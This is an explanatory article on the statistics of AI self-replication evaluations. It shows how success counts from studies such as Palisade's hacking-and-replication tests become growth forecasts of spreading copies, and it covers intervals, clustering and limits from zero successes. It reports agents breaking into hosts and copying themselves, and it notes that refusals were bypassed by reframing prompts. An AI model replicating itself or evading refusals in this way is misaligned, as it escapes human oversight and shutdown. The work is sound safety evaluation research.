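# From small-sample AI replication tests to forecasts of spread: how statistical uncertainty carries through

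## From test runs to a forecast of spread

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI agent to set up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is a program that lets the model run commands and use tools. A full copy needs the harness, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and a machine powerful enough to run them. AI safety researchers watch this ability closely because there is no single way to shut down copies spread over many machines.

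Estimating whether a population of such copies would grow takes two steps. Evaluators first let an agent attempt the task many times inside a closed network and count its successes. A growth model then applies the success rate once for each generation of copies, much as epidemiologists estimate how far an infection will spread from the number of people each patient infects. But a few dozen runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and the growth model compounds any error in it.

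### The quantities in a growth model

A *copy* is a running replica of an agent that could also replicate. A *host* is a computer that an agent tries to take over and run a copy on. A *run* is one trial of an agent in an evaluation. The *success probability*, p, is the chance that one attempt on one host produces a copy. The number of *attempts per copy*, c, is how many hosts a copy tries before it stops or someone removes it.

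Multiplying the two gives the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new copies that one copy produces in its lifetime:

R = c × p

A *generation* is one step from copies to the copies they produce. If R is the same in every generation, N starting copies lead to an average of N × Rⁿ copies in the nth generation. If c = 10 and p = 0.2, R is 2, and a single copy has an average of 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. If p is 0.05 instead, R is 0.5, and a thousand copies fall to an average of about one by the tenth generation.

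The *threshold* between these two outcomes is R = 1, or equivalently p = 1/c. When R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the line of copies dies out. When R is exactly 1, the average size stays constant, but chance variation still eventually ends every line. When R is above 1, lasting growth is possible, though a line can still die out early.

Such a forecast involves two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a gardener sows 47 seeds from a large sack and 9 come up. The sack's true germination rate could be 19%, but it could easily be 15% or 25%. This is *parameter uncertainty*, which means not knowing the true value of an input. More data reduces it, so sowing another thousand seeds would narrow the range considerably. Now suppose the gardener learns that the rate is exactly 20% and plants five more seeds. There is a 33% chance that none comes up, a 41% chance that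 exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. This is *chance variation*, the spread of outcomes that remains even when every input is known, so more data can't remove it. In the forecast, the sack's germination rate corresponds to p, and the five seeds correspond to the attempts of a single copy.

### Palisade's experiment of May 2026

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has published the fullest counts for the whole task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether a model could both break into a machine and install a working model there, two abilities that earlier work had mostly tested separately. They also tested whether the new copy could repeat the process.

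In the main experiment, the agent worked inside one software container, a sealed environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and its target was in another on an isolated network. The target ran a web application that the researchers had built for the test, with one easily exploited weakness and no defences. The researchers prompted the agent to take control of the named target and set up a copy there, and no human intervened after that. They scored eight milestones separately in each run and counted the run as a success if it reached the last one, in which the model on the target machine answered requests.

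The table gives the counts, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it installed | Successes / runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 / 37 | 16% |
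| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 / 36 | 33% |

The column on weights shows which model each copy runs. Alibaba publishes the weights of these Qwen models, so a Qwen agent can copy its own weights to a new host. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish theirs, and an agent built on Claude or GPT reaches its model over the internet. In the test, those agents installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their success rates measure how well they can break in and install a large model, but each copy they start is a Qwen agent, with a Qwen agent's chances at the next host. If every agent made five attempts, an Opus 4.6 agent, with its 81% success rate, would start about four copies on average. Each of those copies, with a 19% success rate, would then start about 0.96. Growth after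 the first generation therefore depends on the 19% rate.

Even for the Qwen models, the measured rate is not quite p. By definition, p counts only copies that are able to continue, whereas Palisade counted a run as a success once the installed model responded, whether or not it could carry on. Air and colleagues tested continuation separately, in a variant where the agent also had to launch the new copy against the next target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (6%) and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16. Air and colleagues describe these rates as close to those of the standard set-up, but the larger model's 6% is only about a third of its standard rate of 19%. When replicas of Qwen3.5-122B attacked other targets at the second and third steps, the success rates were 9% and 6%.

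The researchers also ran one unbroken chain of copies outside the containers. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine with one prompt, and it copied itself through three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The four machines were on three continents. This run shows that a chain is possible, but it cannot show growth because each copy had exactly one target and so could leave at most one successor.

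All of this concerns agents that were told to replicate. Air and colleagues measured capability, which is whether a system can replicate if it tries, rather than propensity, which is whether it tries at all. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) studies propensity because earlier studies mostly looked at agents under a direct order to replicate. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models tested in that study attempted replication under operational pressure, but that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. A growth forecast built on p therefore assumes an agent that is already trying to spread, for whatever reason.

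### Other tests of replication

A year earlier, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) had tested 32 AI systems ten times each in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Eleven succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model of 14 billion parameters to 70% for one of 123 billion. Their standard for a finished copy was somewhat stricter than Palisade's, because both the model and its agent program had to be running on the target device and answering queries. But the task was easier, because the agent already had access to that device. The 70% rate is therefore the chance of installing a copy on an accessible device, and it cannot be used as p when the agent must first gain access. The estimates are also coarse, since with ten trials each success changes the rate by ten percentage points.

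*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the components of replication separately. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, replicating onto new computing hardware, and persisting there for long periods. Its scores are "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest variants of 9 families. For one task with independent attempts, a pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. The component scores also can't be combined into p, because nobody ran the components one after another as a single task. Models did badly at passing identity checks and at setting up robust, lasting deployments, two things that a short test on a prepared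 machine doesn't require.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an evidence review from October 2026, rates Pan and colleagues' evidence for autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and treats *RepliBench* as weak evidence against it. The two studies conflict largely because they measured different things. An agent can be good at copying itself to a machine it can already reach but poor at renting one under a false name. The review also finds that neither study shows replication sustained without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, a gap that is harder to explain away.

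Newer experiments come closer to observing spread directly. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into a closed network of 33 hosts, which they had seeded with common weaknesses, and left it alone for seven days. Over 15 experiments, it copied itself to a mean of 20.4 hosts through a mean of 5.1 generations. It used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers credit much of the result to a purpose-built harness, whereas Palisade used general-purpose ones, so a success probability applies to a model and harness together. The agent reached about 62% of the network on average, but this share differs from p because it measures the extent of spread after a week without accounting for the number of attempts.

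In October 2026 two researchers at Anthropic reported the highest success yet. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, says that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on an isolated network in four of five trials, and seven in the fifth. That is 39 of 40 machines, but the machines within a trial shared one network and one history, so the result is much weaker evidence than 40 separate runs. The model that GLM-5.2 spread was a smaller one with 8 billion parameters, which raises the same question about the next generation as the Claude and GPT rows in Palisade's table. The news report also says that debugging notes passed between generations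 raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. If that holds elsewhere, p can rise over successive generations.

### Nine successes in 47 runs

Palisade's result for Qwen3.5-122B serves well as a running example, since the model carried its own weights, had to break in first, and succeeded often enough to give a rate but not often enough to make the answer obvious. Nine successes in 47 runs give an estimated p of 0.191. Assume that each copy makes five attempts, so that c = 5. Then

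R = 5 × 9/47 ≈ 0.96

which lies just under the threshold. Taken at face value, it means that every line of copies eventually dies out. But with five attempts per copy the threshold is p = 0.2, and 20% of 47 runs is 9.4 runs. The line between extinction and possible growth falls between nine successes and ten. One more success would have given an R of 1.06.

These figures are illustrative calculations from a simple model, not forecasts of how Qwen3.5-122B would spread on the open internet. They assume that any copy that responds can continue replicating, and that the rate measured on an undefended test machine applies to every host a copy might meet. Both assumptions probably make R too high. Improvement in later models would raise R. In Palisade's counts, the rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later.

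The value of c is an assumption, because no evaluation described here measured how many hosts a copy could try before someone removed it. Palisade gave each agent one target and its address. Air and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable graphics processors. If so, c could be below one. Based on other figures in the same paper, however, c could be far higher. One replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion, which leaves time for 240 hour-long attempts if enough hosts exist. The threshold success probability would then be about 0.4%. Much smaller changes in c can move R from below one to above one in the running example. With the same nine successes, R is 0.77 at four attempts per copy and 1.15 at six.

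## What a few dozen runs say about the success rate

The running example multiplies an assumed number, c = 5, by a measured one, 9/47, which is less certain than it looks. If the true success probability were exactly 9/47 and someone repeated the 47 runs, the number of successes would fall between 4 and 14 about 96% of the time and would be ten or more 41% of the time. Statistics has good standard methods for estimating which rates could plausibly have produced a given count. It is harder to decide which runs belong in the count and whether a rate from one machine applies to any other.

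### Confidence intervals and credible intervals

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated with a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. If a hundred laboratories each ran the same agent 47 times and computed an interval from their own counts, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true success rate. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that any one laboratory's interval contains the true rate, because this approach treats the true rate as a fixed number that is either in the interval or not.

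A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and a prior assumption. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test, and combines it with the results to get the *posterior distribution*, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior distribution at each end. Having to choose a prior is a drawback, but a forecasting simulation can draw values of p from the posterior distribution, whereas a confidence interval supplies only two endpoints.

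Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often read confidence intervals as credible intervals. For counts like Palisade's, this mistake makes little difference if the prior treats all success rates as equally plausible, because the two intervals are then nearly the same.

### Computing the interval

Write k for the number of successes, n for the number of runs, and p̂ = k/n for the observed rate. The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of the title above), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. This *normal-approximation* or Wald interval is

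p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. For 9/47 it is 5.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 7.9% to 30.4%.

The weakness of this formula is that it computes the standard error from the observed rate, which is itself uncertain. The *Wilson interval* instead tests every candidate value of p with the standard error that would hold if that value were true, and keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the two endpoints gives, with z = 1.96,

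(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For nine successes in 47 runs, this becomes

(0.1915 + 0.0409 ± 1.96 × 0.0611) / 1.0817

or 10.4% to 32.5%. The endpoints are easy to check. If the true rate were 10.4%, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the observed 19.1% would lie 1.96 standard errors above it. At 32.5% the standard error would be 6.8 points, and 19.1% would lie 1.96 of them below. The interval therefore reaches further up than down.

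The Bayesian calculation is simpler. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior is a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers:

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

For the running example, the posterior is Beta(10, 39), and its middle 95% runs from 10.5% to 32.6%. Its mean is 10/49, or 20.4%, slightly above the observed rate because the flat prior pulls the estimate towards 50%.

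The table compares the three methods on the running example and on two of Palisade's Claude results.

| Result | Observed rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, 9/47 | 19.1% | 7.9% to 30.4% | 10.4% to 32.5% | 10.5% to 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, 2/36 | 5.6% | −1.9% to 13.0% | 1.5% to 18.1% | 1.7% to 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 29/36 | 80.6% | 67.6% to 93.5% | 65.0% to 90.2% | 64.8% to 90.2% |

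For Opus 4, the normal approximation includes impossible negative success rates, and its upper end is five percentage points too low. The Wilson intervals for the two Claude models are far apart, so luck in 36 runs does not explain the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 on this task. The intervals for Opus 4 and Qwen3.5-122B overlap from 10% to 18%, so their ranking is much less certain.

### Which intervals keep their stated coverage

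The *coverage* of a method is the share of repeated experiments in which its interval contains the true rate. If a method's 95% intervals contain the true rate only 85% of the time, they make results look more precise than they are. To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 test results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them.

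The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at every sample size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and Beta posteriors stayed close to their stated coverage throughout. The older Clopper-Pearson method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are wider than necessary. For 9/47, it gives 9.1% to 33.3%.

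The simulated rates came from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which may have favored that method. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with rates from other distributions, including one that clustered around 17%, close to Palisade's result. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide at small sample sizes, which is a cautious error, but this error shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

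Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that intervals from the normal approximation missed the true rate more often, because his simulations gave more weight to rates near 0 and 1. Across twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, these intervals contained the true rate 80% of the time with 30 runs and 88% with 50, compared with 96% and 95% for Wilson intervals. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, the normal approximation contained the true rate only 17% of the time, against 91% for Wilson. Many of the misses come from samples with no successes or no failures, for which the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width.

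Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for single success rates, and Air and colleagues use them in their chart of Palisade's results. For nine successes in 47 runs, the choice of formula moves the endpoints by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The choice matters more for two successes in 36 runs, and most when there are no successes.

### The error that a growth model inherits

For a forecast of spread, the error in p should be measured relative to p, not in percentage points, because a growth model multiplies by p in every generation. If the true p is twice the estimate, the true R is also twice its estimate, and the forecast for the second generation is too low by a factor of four.

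Relative errors become ordinary differences on a logarithmic scale, so the useful quantity is the uncertainty in log p. It follows from the standard error through the delta method, which treats a curve as a straight line over short distances. The slope of log p is 1/p, so an error of a given size in p becomes that error divided by p on the log scale. The variance of the observed rate is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p² gives (1 − p)/(np), and substituting k for its expected value np leaves

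variance of log p̂ ≈ 1/k − 1/n

For the running example, the variance of log p is 1/9 − 1/47 = 0.090. The standard error is the square root, 0.30, and 1.96 standard errors come to 0.59. Undoing the logarithm, we know p only to within a factor of about 1.8 either way, or roughly from 11% to 34%.

The order of the three results in the table changes on this scale. Opus 4 has the narrowest Wilson interval in percentage points, at 17 points against 22 for Qwen3.5-122B and 25 for Opus 4.6. But its relative error is a factor of 3.8 either way, compared with only 1.17 for Opus 4.6. When successes are rare, the 1/k term dominates, so precision depends far more on the number of successes than on the number of runs. Two successes therefore provide little information about growth.

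By the same formula, an evaluator would need about 490 runs, ten times Palisade's 47, to estimate a success rate near 19% to within a factor of 1.2. At a rate of 2%, the same precision would require about 5,700 runs. Each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so the graphics processors for that many runs would cost a lot.

Bowyer and colleagues consider delta-method intervals unreliable at small sample sizes, and the formula is undefined when k = 0. The method is best used for a quick estimate of the error's size, and the Wilson method or the Beta posterior for the interval itself.

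### Converting a best-of-ten score

Some evaluations don't report a single-run rate. *RepliBench*, for example, reports pass@10, for which one success in ten attempts is enough. If the attempts are independent and every task is equally hard, the ten attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, and p = 1 − (1 − pass@10)^(1/10)

A pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of 6.7% per run. Near the top of the scale, small differences in pass@10 correspond to large differences in the per-run rate, which is 21% at a pass@10 of 90% and 37% at 99%. With five attempts per copy, the threshold of p = 0.2 corresponds to a pass@10 of 89%. Qwen3.5-122B, just under that threshold, would score about 88%.

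The conversion from pass@10 to a single-run rate changes if some tasks are harder than others. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest, its pass@10 and its single-run rate are both 50%. Across mixed tasks, an average pass@10 of 50% is compatible with any average single-run rate from 6.7% to 50%, and the formula returns the bottom of that range. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) therefore compute the metric for each task before averaging. Estimating the single-run rate also requires the task-level counts.

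Ten tries at one task may also not resemble what a spreading agent would do. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) point out that pass@k was designed for code generation, where a failed program leaves the problem unchanged and the user can pick out the one that works. An agent operating software, by contrast, changes its surroundings. This matters even more for an intruder, because a failed attempt may crash the target or alert its owner, which changes the odds of the next attempt on that host. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that single-attempt success is what matters in practice. The p in R = c × p must also be a single-attempt rate, because c counts attempts on separate hosts.

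### What counts as a run and what counts as a success

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a single-run success rate always depends on the testers' choices as well as the model: how they prompted it, how they scored the results, what threat they had in mind and how they sampled. A reported rate therefore needs a careful description of these choices. Two such choices affect Palisade's counts, one in the denominator and one in the numerator.

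The denominator of 47 leaves out refusals. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B against the first target 124 times, and the model refused 77 times. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 9/124, or 7.3%, with a Wilson interval from 3.9% to 13.2%. At five attempts per copy, R would drop from 0.96 to 0.36. Counting refusals also changes comparisons between models. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 tie at 33% when refusals are left out, but their rates are 27% (16/59) and 15% (12/82) when every run is counted.

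The right denominator depends on the scenario. If every new attempt carried a fresh chance of refusal, refused attempts would count as failures and 9/124 would be the better estimate. But the refusals depended heavily on wording. Air and colleagues tried 22 variants of the prompt, presenting the task as, for example, a competition, a security test or a research exercise, and found that refusals were inconsistent and easy to avoid by reframing. The same model refused none of 114 runs against a second target and 327 of 421 against a third, and they attribute the refusals against the third to the target's name appearing in the prompt. In Palisade's unbroken chain, each copy passed its own prompt to the next, so later copies could reuse a wording that had worked. Anyone deliberately releasing such an agent could also train the refusals out of an open-weight model. For a forecast about an agent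 already trying to spread, 9/47 is therefore the more relevant figure, though it may be affected by selection, because the prompts in the runs where the model complied may also have made the task easier.

The numerator has the opposite bias because it includes replicas that might not have launched the next attack. The stricter variant, which required that launch, had a success rate of 2/32, with a Wilson interval from 1.7% to 20.1%. About half of that interval overlaps the interval for 9/47. If the two true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide would appear about 18% of the time by Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the stricter rate is close to the standard one or only a third of it. The stricter rate is the correct input for the growth model, but it is estimated from only two successes.

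### One machine tested many times

All 47 runs attacked the same prepared application, so the interval from 10% to 33% estimates how often this agent would succeed against that application. A forecast of spread needs the success rate averaged over all the hosts a copy would encounter. D'Oro and colleagues draw the same distinction between how reliably an agent solves one problem and how well it copes across problems, and they show that a high success rate on fixed tasks can coexist with almost no ability to handle different ones. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes of successful runs on OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use, and replayed them with a small script that took no input from the screen. The script scored 71.1%, against 70.6% for the frontier model whose actions it repeated. On a benchmark that varied the data, appearance and starting state of each task, the model scored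 45.7% and the script 6.9%.

Statisticians describe the problem as *clustering*. Runs against one target share whatever makes it easy or hard, so their results tend to go together. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly. It is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between targets, from 0 if all targets are equally hard to 1 if each target either always or never falls. With m runs per target, the variance of the average exceeds that of independent runs by the *design effect*:

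design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent runs that would give the same information.

Suppose ρ = 0.1, a fairly mild correlation. Forty-eight runs against 48 different targets still count as 48 independent runs. With four runs on each of twelve targets, the design effect is 1.3 and the effective sample size is about 37. With all 48 runs on a single target, the effective sample size is about eight, and more runs would barely help because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is ten. In the running example, putting every run on one target would widen the Wilson interval to roughly 5% to 53% and increase the relative error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 4.

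ρ can't be estimated from a single target, and its values in other kinds of test vary widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which examines errors in the notes that an AI agent writes for itself, used 36 facts with ten runs on each and found a correlation of 0.077. Even this low correlation gave a design effect of 1.69, which raised the number of runs needed for a reliable comparison from 97 per group to 164. Arawjo ran six models five times each on nine standard benchmarks and found a typical correlation of about 0.75 between repeated runs on the same question. If runs on the same target machine were that strongly correlated, Palisade's 47 runs would provide little more information about other machines than one or two runs would.

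The remedy is to keep run-to-run noise apart from differences between targets. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of an average success rate over T targets with m runs each. In slightly simplified notation, it is

τ²/T + v/(T × m)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across targets, and v is the average run-to-run variance within a target. Extra runs shrink only the second term, but extra targets shrink both. In their worked example, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts on each, the correct standard error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. A simple safeguard is to compute one success rate per task and base the interval on the spread of those rates, as *EpiBench* (2026) does for AI agents that analyse biological data.

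A *hierarchical model* estimates both layers together. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues tested, each group of questions has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution centred on an overall rate, and the individual results follow the group's rate. The model also estimates from the data how widely the groups differ. In their simulations of clustered results, only this method kept its stated coverage at all sample sizes. Methods that ignored the groups fell short, and so did the usual correction for clustering, which also relies on the normal approximation. For replication tests, the groups would be target machines, and a growth model should use the posterior for the overall rate.

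All 47 runs also used the same harness. Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B in one general-purpose harness and the smaller Qwen models in another, so the gap between 19% and 33% compares two combinations of model and harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks to see how much such combinations matter, using a coefficient from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a perfectly stable ranking). Rankings of fixed combinations scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models, regardless of harness, scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most 0.10. This is less of a problem for growth forecasts, because a full copy includes the harness, so the model and harness spread together.

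### Palisade's rates at successive hops

Palisade tested Qwen3.5-122B against more than one target. After the first *hop*, or step in the chain, the researchers saved a snapshot of a machine on which the agent had installed a working copy. They used that copy to attack a second target, then repeated the procedure for a third hop with two alternative targets. The table shows the results for each hop. The last three columns exclude refusals.

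| Hop | Refusals / all runs | Gained full control | Replica responded | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 / 124 | 30 / 47 (64%) | 9 / 47 (19%) | 10% to 33% |
| 2 | 0 / 114 | 107 / 114 (94%) | 10 / 114 (9%) | 5% to 15% |
| 3 | 327 / 421 | 90 / 94 (96%) | 6 / 94 (6%) | 3% to 13% |

By a standard chi-squared test, differences this large would arise about 5% of the time if the true success rate were the same at every hop. This is suggestive but not decisive evidence that the rates differ. Pooling all 255 runs gives 25 successes, or 9.8%, with a Wilson interval from 6.7% to 14.1%. That interval is narrow only because pooling treats the three hops as one experiment. *EpiBench*'s method, which uses one rate per hop, gives an average of 11.4% and an interval from below zero to 28%. The impossible lower limit is a sign that three groups are too few for the method, but the interval's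 width better reflects how uncertain the success rate for hosts in general remains after only three hops.

The target and the attacking copy both changed at each hop, so the falling rates could mean either that copies get worse at replicating or that the later targets were harder. Breaking in became more reliable after the first hop, so the later targets were not harder to enter. But among runs that gained full control of the target, the share that ended with a working replica fell from 30% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 7% at the third. That drop could come from a flaw in the installation that the attacking copy inherited, or from later targets being harder to install a model on. Runs that start from the same snapshot also share its faults, so they form another cluster.

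If differences between the targets explain the drop, a forecast should use the average p across targets, which stays the same from one generation to the next. If the copies degrade, p falls with each generation, and a forecast that uses the 19% from the first hop overstates growth in every later one. Separating the two explanations would take a crossed experiment, in which the original agent attacks the second and third targets and the later copies attack the first.

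## What zero or very few successes can rule out

Three of the ten models in Palisade's main experiment never produced a working replica. Putting their observed success rate of zero into R = c × p gives R = 0 for any number of attempts, which is far more certainty than the data support. GPT-5 failed all 47 of its attempts, but an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would do the same 62% of the time. A run of failures does put an upper limit on p, and if that limit is below 1/c, it rules out growth.

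### The rule of three

Suppose each run succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is slightly lower.

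| Model | Result | 3/n | Exact limit on p | Highest R at c = 5 | Highest R at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0/85 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0/47 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 0.31 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0/25 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 0.56 | 2.26 |

These limits are one-sided, so the whole 5% error allowance applies to the upper end, whereas a two-sided interval splits it between both ends. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a commentary on small medical trials, points out that the exact formula, unlike the rule of three, also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n.

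Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, explain that the rule puts an upper limit of three on the average number of successes in another n runs, but the actual number can be higher by chance. With a flat prior, a second long series would have more than three successes about 6% of the time and more than four about 3%. They therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for counts.

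### How many failures rule out growth

Growth requires p to exceed 1/c. After n straight failures, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which equals 1/c when n = 3c. Ruling out growth at 95% confidence therefore takes about three straight failures for every attempt a copy can make. The exact numbers are slightly smaller: 14 failures for five attempts per copy, 59 for 20, and 718 for the 240 that typical detection times might allow. If c = 20, GPT-5.1's 85 failures are enough to rule out growth at 95% confidence, but GPT-5's 47 are not. 99% confidence would require 90 failures, more than either model had.

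Of the three records, only Qwen3.5-35B's applies directly to a line of copies, because the GPT agents install Qwen3.5-122B rather than their own model. Qwen3.5-35B's 25 failures rule out growth in the number of copies if each copy makes at most eight attempts.

These limits are cautious in one respect, because they count every replica that responds, including any that couldn't continue. But all the runs attacked a single machine, and success rates may differ on others. If rates vary between machines according to a Beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, 85 failures on one machine are consistent with an average rate across machines as high as 13.5%, and with R as high as 2.7 at twenty attempts. The limits also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs against the same target.

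One success raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. In the stricter variant of Palisade's test, where the new copy had to launch the next attack, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded twice in 32 runs, which gives an exact one-sided upper limit of 18.4%. At five attempts per copy, R is then at most 0.92, which narrowly rules out growth in the running example. A third success would have raised the limit to 22.5%, above the 20% threshold for growth. The two-sided Wilson interval for two successes ends at 20.1%, so it does not quite rule out growth.

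### How much the prior matters

With no successes, the posterior distribution for p depends heavily on the prior. A Beta(a, b) prior acts roughly like earlier data with a successes and b failures, and n new failures turn it into Beta(a, b + n). After nine observed successes, changing a from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the posterior mean from 20.4% to 19.8%. But when there are no observed successes, the estimate is above zero only because a is.

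The table shows what four priors imply for the two GPT records. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. Beta(2, 8) has a mean of 20%, close to the average across Palisade's ten models. Beta(1, 99) represents a sceptic who expects about one success in a hundred attempts.

| Prior | 95% limit after 0/47 | Chance that p > 5% | 95% limit after 0/85 | Chance that p > 5% |
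|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 6.1% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Beta(2, 8) | 8.2% | 22% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 2.0% | under 0.1% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |

If each copy makes twenty attempts, the threshold for growth is a 5% success rate per attempt. After 47 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is below 5% with the Jeffreys prior but above it with the flat prior, although statisticians use both as neutral starting points. After 85 failures, the limit is below 5% with all four priors, so growth is unlikely, though with Beta(2, 8) the limit is only just below.

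Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that analysts should use what they already know when choosing a prior. A flat prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which is often absurd. In their example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up in scans, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. A prior built around the older agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a limit of 0.11%, about one-sixteenth as high.

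This advice is harder to apply to AI agents. The natural reference point is the previous model, but a prior fitted to GPT-5.1 would have been badly wrong about GPT-5.4. A forecaster who has observed no successes should therefore report results under several priors.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper limit in a further calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the posterior mean, so the "conservative" input made illness look less likely. In a growth model, an upper limit on p tends to overstate growth, but it is still one extreme value, and a forecast should use the whole posterior.

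### Testing each step separately

When complete runs never succeed, evaluators can still learn from how far the agent gets. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the *milestone method* for this purpose. The evaluator divides the task into steps with a fixed order and starts the agent several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each step. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

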